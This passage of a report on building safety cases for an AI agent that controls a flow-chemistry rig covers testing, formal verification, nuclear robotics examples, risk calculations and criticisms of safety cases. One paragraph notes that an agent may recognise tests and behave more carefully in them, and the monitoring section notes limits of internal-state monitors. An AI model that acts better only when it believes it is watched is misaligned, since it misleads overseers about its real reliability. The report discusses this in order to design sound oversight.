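Evidence about the interlock and everything else outside the agent still applies to a new version, as long as the agent's commands go through the same checks. The laboratory can also keep its collection of staged problems and past failures. Repeating 228 staged problems after each update would take less than ten days at one an hour. Conservative Bayesian inference might reduce the number needed, but only if the laboratory could justify its confidence that the new version was considerably better than the target. Tests that only just showed the old version meeting the target would not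 justify that confidence.

### Evidence besides testing

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, including ones a tester would never try. AI has made substantial progress in this kind of mathematics. Kelly and colleagues list AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among the achievements of 2026.

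However, a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. An engineer can write one for the rig's range check, such as that it never passes on a temperature above 150 °C. Nobody can write a complete statement of which experiments are safe, so nobody can prove that the agent will choose only safe ones. Formal verification is therefore most useful for the ordinary software around an agent, where it could replace much of the testing. Verifying that software would not detect a loose sensor or show that 150 °C was the right limit.

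Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The 2021 advisory report for ONR distinguishes explaining why a system took an action from understanding the system well enough to predict what it will do next. A safety case depends mainly on being able to predict. In March 2026 Adelard still described the decision-making of current AI applications as opaque, and saw this as one reason hazards are hard to analyse.

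A more modest use would be an alarm that goes off when there are signs inside the model that the model has misread an instrument. To show with 99% confidence that the alarm misses no more than one misreading in 100, the laboratory would have to produce 459 misreadings, and the alarm would have to catch them all. Misreadings that researchers provoke might also look different inside the model from those that arise in normal work.

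Alignment training aims to make a model follow its developers' intentions, for example by refusing dangerous requests and admitting uncertainty. It could lower the number of demands on the interlock, but it does not show how often the model will fail.

If an aligned agent can tell a test from real work and takes more care in the test, its test results will be better than its real performance, however many runs it completes. The laboratory could reduce this problem by staging faults during ordinary shifts, with nothing in the agent's instructions or data to mark them as tests. For example, it could give the agent a false reading from a sensor that the interlock does not use.

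## What would a complete safety case for an AI agent look like?

A complete safety case for an AI agent would specify one version of the agent, one piece of equipment and one set of permitted actions, and rely mainly on protection that the agent cannot affect. The closest published examples, both unfinished, come from British nuclear robotics and cover robot arms in a sealed cabinet and a robot in a fuel pond. A laboratory could borrow much of their structure for the flow-chemistry rig.

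### The robotic glovebox

*Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed review of applying SACE* (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case for a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for radioactive material) in which two robot arms would do the work. An AI system would use cameras to find a radioactive sample, then decide how to cut, clean and package it. The arms and glovebox were real, but the AI system was hypothetical.

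The team used SACE, a method for autonomous systems that the University of York published in 2022. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* describes it as the first methodology to set out a detailed process for such safety cases. It has eight stages:

1. Define where the system will work, what it can do and which situations it will meet.
2. Find the decisions that could lead to harm.
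3. Write rules for the whole system that would prevent that harm.
4. Turn the rules into requirements for individual parts, such as the cameras.
5. Show that the design meets the requirements.
6. Deal with failures of the parts.
7. Plan for conditions outside the ones defined at the start.
8. Verify the finished system.

The search for harmful decisions is the most useful stage for an AI agent. Analysts compare the true state of the equipment with what the system believes about it. On the flow-chemistry rig, the agent might be about to raise the temperature:

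| | Agent believes the liquid is flowing | Agent believes the tube is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid is flowing | Normal heating | A wasted run |
| Tube is blocked | The agent heats reactive liquid that is sitting still | The agent stops heating and calls for help |

An analysis that looked only for broken parts would list the blockage, but could miss the agent's decision to keep heating.

In one of the glovebox scenarios, an arm carrying an object hits its supporting frame, and the damage breaches the cabinet. The team therefore wrote a rule that a moving arm must keep a safe distance from the frame. In another scenario, an arm grips a radioactive object with the wrong tool and spreads contamination inside the cabinet.

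Mulvana and colleagues' aim implies a top claim that the robotic glovebox is acceptably safe for processing nuclear material, though they do not state it. The main branches would follow SACE's stages. The evidence so far consists of a description of the operating conditions, the analysis of decisions and the resulting rules. The team had finished two stages and estimated that the project was about 40% complete. The glovebox had so many possible tasks that they analysed only four: moving an arm, grasping an object, preparing to cut a sample and classifying objects. They had not yet shown that the vision system met its requirements.

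Mulvana and colleagues also found that SACE does not explain how to check that analysts have considered every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. This gap is serious even for a glovebox, which is an unusually easy setting with controlled lighting, pressure and humidity. A rig that makes new mixtures would be harder to analyse.

They estimate that adding a safety case for the AI roughly doubles the time spent on safety assurance. They found that fixed automation could easily handle many of the decisions they had planned to give to the AI. They also warn that SACE cannot be applied once the hardware is settled, although their own project had hardware constraints from the start. A laboratory that adds an agent to an existing rig should therefore expect to modify the rig.

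The glovebox was also one of the two applications in the 2023 trial by Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR. According to ONR, the participants did not think it possible to put a reliability figure on the AI. The most important engineering change they identified was to replace the ordinary glovebox with a container strong enough to withstand any force the arms might exert in a fault. The safety case would then have to show that the container's wall holds, which engineers can calculate and test, rather than that the AI never drives an arm into it.

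### The robot in the fuel pond

The 2023 example from Anderson and Dennis concerns an imaginary robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. Its top claim is that the robot is adequately safe for that task. The main branches are:

- a study of the alternatives, with reasons for choosing this one
- the hazards
- the safety requirements that follow from the hazards
- the design's compliance with those requirements
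- the robot's use within the site's safety management system
- compliance with standards and good practice

The case covers only one hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. It leaves out others, such as a hydrogen explosion at the pond's surface or a breakdown that strands the robot. Anderson and Dennis estimate from experience of such ponds that the radiation dose from a collision would be under 2 millisieverts, but a real case would use the site's own data.

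Anderson and Dennis offered two ways to deal with a collision: the whiskers that cut power to the propellers, and a separate program that would steer the robot away from an obstacle by following written rules. A warning from either an ultrasonic or laser sensor or the AI that interprets camera images would trigger this program. Engineers could check its rules mathematically by exploring every state the program can reach. Because the available tools could not check the timing of the actual code, a timer would stop the robot if it reacted too late. Anderson and Dennis thought the whiskers could be used immediately, but the steering program needed better tools.

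Much of the case is placeholders for documents that a real project would supply. It also assumes that an earlier study found an autonomous robot necessary. A real licensee would have to explain, for example, why a robot steered by a person through a cable would not be adequate.

### A structure for AI systems in general

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often call a system "no worse than" another without showing that the other system is safe. No more than about 10% of the studies linked safety claims to monitoring after deployment.

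Their 2026 proposal sorts claims into three types: that a system is safe, outright or compared with another; that it is safe only within stated conditions; and that it cannot do a particular harmful thing, because of outside controls or the model's own limits. The rig's safety case would mostly need claims about stated conditions and outside controls. A claim that the model would refuse a dangerous command would be much weaker, since it would depend on the model's behaviour.

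The paper's worked example shows that a comparison may prove little. An AI system replaced one of two people who score bids for government contracts. Across 200 synthetic bids, the AI and a person gave inconsistent scores 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse and perhaps slightly better. But the difference is less than one bid in 200, and two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. A laboratory that compared its agent with a chemist would also need to know how safely the chemist worked.

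Adelard offers applicants three arguments that are more useful for physical equipment: the AI's failures do no harm, other equipment prevents the harm, or the AI removes greater risks than it creates. Different hazards on the same rig may need different arguments.

### The case for the flow-chemistry rig

The rig's top claim could read: "For one year, version 4 of the agent may choose the temperature, pressure, flow rates and mixture within the stated limits, using only the listed reagents, in the ventilated enclosure in Room 12. The risk to people is as low as reasonably practicable."

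In the table, a "trip" means that the interlock has cut the heater's power.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory has found the serious hazards | Analysis of the agent's possible decisions, heat measurements for the permitted mixtures, and review by an outside chemist | The agent may make a dangerous by-product that nobody considered |
| Every permitted setting is safe, in any order | Calculations of the greatest possible heat release, and tests at the limits | A dangerous combination may lie between the tested points |
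| The protection works whatever the agent does | Wiring drawings, tests with the heater stuck on, and failure records for the parts | The hottest liquid may be some distance from the sensor |
| The agent seldom causes a trip | Runs with staged problems, and a tested lockout after three trips in a year | Real work may differ from the tests |
| A supervisor catches slow problems | Results from fake dangerous requests during ordinary shifts | Attention may fade once the agent seems reliable |
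| Every important change gets a review | A fixed model version and a daily check of software and settings | The model's supplier may make a change that the laboratory cannot detect |
| The laboratory will notice if the case stops being true | Records of trips, refused commands and disagreements between sensors | The records cover only what someone chose to measure |
| Permission ends when its conditions fail | Written triggers, a named person with authority, and a test that the agent loses access | Researchers who want results may explain a warning away |

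#### Hazards and the operating envelope

The temperature interlock protects only against overheating. High pressure requires a relief valve, and a solvent leak requires ventilation and a vapour detector that switches off the heater. If a reagent could produce a poisonous gas at a permitted temperature, the simplest solution is to leave it off the list of reagents the agent may use.

A short list of reagents makes the chemistry much easier to check. Six reagents form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, which a chemist could examine individually, while forty form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. The laboratory could begin with six and add others one at a time, reviewing each addition.

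#### Protection independent of the agent

When the temperature reaches 170 °C, the interlock cuts the heater's power and cool solvent flushes the tube. If the agent controls the only pump, it could stop the flush by turning the pump off. The rig therefore needs either a second pump or a switch that takes the pump out of the agent's control during a trip. A power cut would stop both the heater and the pump, leaving hot liquid in the tube. The safety case must therefore also show that the relief valve and the small volume of liquid are enough to prevent harm.

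An engineer could fill the tube with a harmless liquid that boils well above 170 °C, force the heater to stay on, and confirm that the interlock cuts the power. A few such tests can show that the circuit works as designed, but not that it fails only once in 1,000 demands, so that figure has to come mainly from records of how often similar parts fail.

The laboratory then has to turn equipment failures into a risk to people. With three trips a year and one interlock failure in 1,000 demands, the liquid overheats unchecked at most 0.003 times a year. Suppose that someone is close enough to be hurt a fifth of the time, and that one such accident in 50 would kill them:

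0.003 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.000012 deaths a year

That is a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 83,000. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treated a yearly risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The laboratory's risk is higher, so it should look for further improvements. A door that stays locked while the tube is hot might cut the share of time that anyone is nearby to 1%. This would reduce the risk to about 1 in 1.7 million at the cost of a lock. These probabilities are illustrative and cover only overheating, and a real case would add the other hazards.

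#### Evidence about the agent

If the protection is good enough, the safety case needs only a modest claim about the agent. But Adelard points out that when every permitted output is safe, a random number generator would be equally safe. The laboratory must therefore also explain why it wants an agent rather than a conventional optimisation program running within the same limits. If that program found equally good conditions and caused fewer trips, the case for the agent would be weak.

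Evidence about the agent should come mainly from how it handles staged problems, such as blockages and false readings. The agent's own statements of confidence are much less useful. Adelard warns engineers not to treat a model's confidence score as a probability or use it in reliability calculations.

#### Supervision

The case should list the slow problems it relies on a supervisor to catch, such as a colour change or a small leak, and state how long the supervisor has to respond. It should not rely on the supervisor to stop fast overheating.

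#### Control of changes

The laboratory should decide in advance which checks each kind of change requires. For example, it would have to retest a new model version on all the staged problems, and review the chemistry again if it introduced a new reagent.

Lee and colleagues suggest defending an update by showing that the new version is not significantly worse than the old one. But the agent could get steadily worse over many updates even if each one passed that test. If each of ten updates raised the number of trips by 10%, the last version would cause about 2.6 times as many as the original. The laboratory should therefore compare every version with the same fixed target.

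#### Monitoring and withdrawing permission

Adelard distinguishes between monitoring the AI's surroundings, its internal state and its outputs. On the rig, a barcode reader could check the reagent bottles, and ordinary software could check each command. Monitoring the model's internal state is less dependable, because the monitor usually relies on the same model.

The laboratory should suspend the agent after a failed interlock test, an unexplained trip or the appearance of an unapproved model version. It should also act when trips come sooner than expected. If the safety case were right to predict one trip a year, the chance of two or more in the first month would be about 1 in 300. Two trips in that month would therefore be strong evidence that the prediction was wrong, even though the lockout allows three a year.

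The person who can withdraw permission should not depend on the experiment's results, and needs a safe way to withdraw it. Cutting the agent's connection in the middle of a run could leave hot liquid in the tube, so withdrawal should start the same flush that a trip does.

### Four grants of authority

The amount of evidence needed depends on what the laboratory allows the agent to do.

| What the agent may do | What the safety argument depends on | Main additional evidence |
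|---|---|---|
| Advise a chemist | The chemist and the rig's protection | Chemists have the time and information to check the advice |
| Propose commands for approval | The rig's protection, with some help from the approver | How many dangerous proposals approvers let through |
| Act within fixed limits | The rig's protection and the lockout | The full case set out above |
| Act where no independent protection exists | The agent | A failure rate too low for any practical test to show |

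An agent that only gives advice can still cause an accident if a chemist acts on a wrong answer. But the chemist can check the answer elsewhere, and the interlock still works.

Requiring a person to approve each command may add less safety than it appears to, because people approve many dangerous requests. A careful laboratory would design the rig's protection as if the approver accepted everything, which is nearly the protection it would need if the agent acted alone. The approval period still provides useful evidence, because the laboratory can record each proposal, including those the chemist refused, and calculate how many would have caused a trip. The record would be imperfect, because the chemist's corrections influence what the agent proposes next.

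The amount of evidence needed increases most when the independent protection is removed. At 5,000 runs a year, keeping accidents to 0.003 a year means the agent can cause no more than one in about 1.7 million runs. Showing this with 99% confidence would take nearly 900 years of testing at one run an hour. No laboratory could test for that long, and the other kinds of evidence about AI models are too weak to replace testing.

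A laboratory can grant this last kind of authority without realising it, because an agent may have independent protection against one hazard and none against another. The interlock protects people from overheating, but if the agent can make a poisonous gas that no detector can pick up, only the agent's own choices protect them from the gas. The laboratory should therefore check whether each hazard on its list has independent protection.

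There may be exceptions where not using the agent is worse. For example, an agent might operate a valve in a room too radioactive for a person to enter, when doing nothing would allow a larger release. The argument would then be that the agent reduces the overall risk, but this would apply only to that emergency, not to routine use.

### Criticisms of safety cases

A long safety case can be worthless. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably escaped during mid-air refuelling and reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those who wrote it had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had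 flown for 30 years, and the work had become mere paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open.

A research group whose AI agent has run for six months without an accident may already believe that the agent is safe and write the safety case to confirm it. The best defence is to write the case before buying the equipment, while the findings can still change the design. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong.

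Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a broader objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, and that analysts should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches.

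Defenders can answer the first point by building the search for faults into the process. ONR already expects a safety case to describe its own weak points. For the rig, a reviewer from outside the research group could have the job of refuting each claim, starting with the doubts in the table. The reviewer might propose a mixture that heats up away from the sensor, and the group would have to test it or remove it from the list. This requires a capable reviewer, and a university laboratory may have no outside regulator to insist on one.

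Leveson's point about evidence is harder to answer. The best reply is that the alternatives to safety cases are also weak for AI agents. Regulators have not written detailed technical rules for agents that run chemical equipment, so a laboratory has to make its own safety argument. Writing that argument down at least lets someone else find the gaps.

A safety case can also be too long. In November 2025, Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found that nuclear safety cases had grown beyond what the risks warranted. The UK government has acknowledged that companies already struggle to tell how much evidence is enough, and with AI they may be tempted to supply everything available. Mistakes are also harder to find in long documents, so shortening a safety case can improve safety as well as save money.

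The effort put into a safety case should depend on how much harm the equipment could do. A rig that holds 50 millilitres of solvent in a closed steel cabinet might need only a few pages, most of them about the cabinet. A rig connected to a 200-litre drum would need a full safety case. If the experiment works equally well on the small rig, the laboratory should choose that rig before writing anything about the agent.
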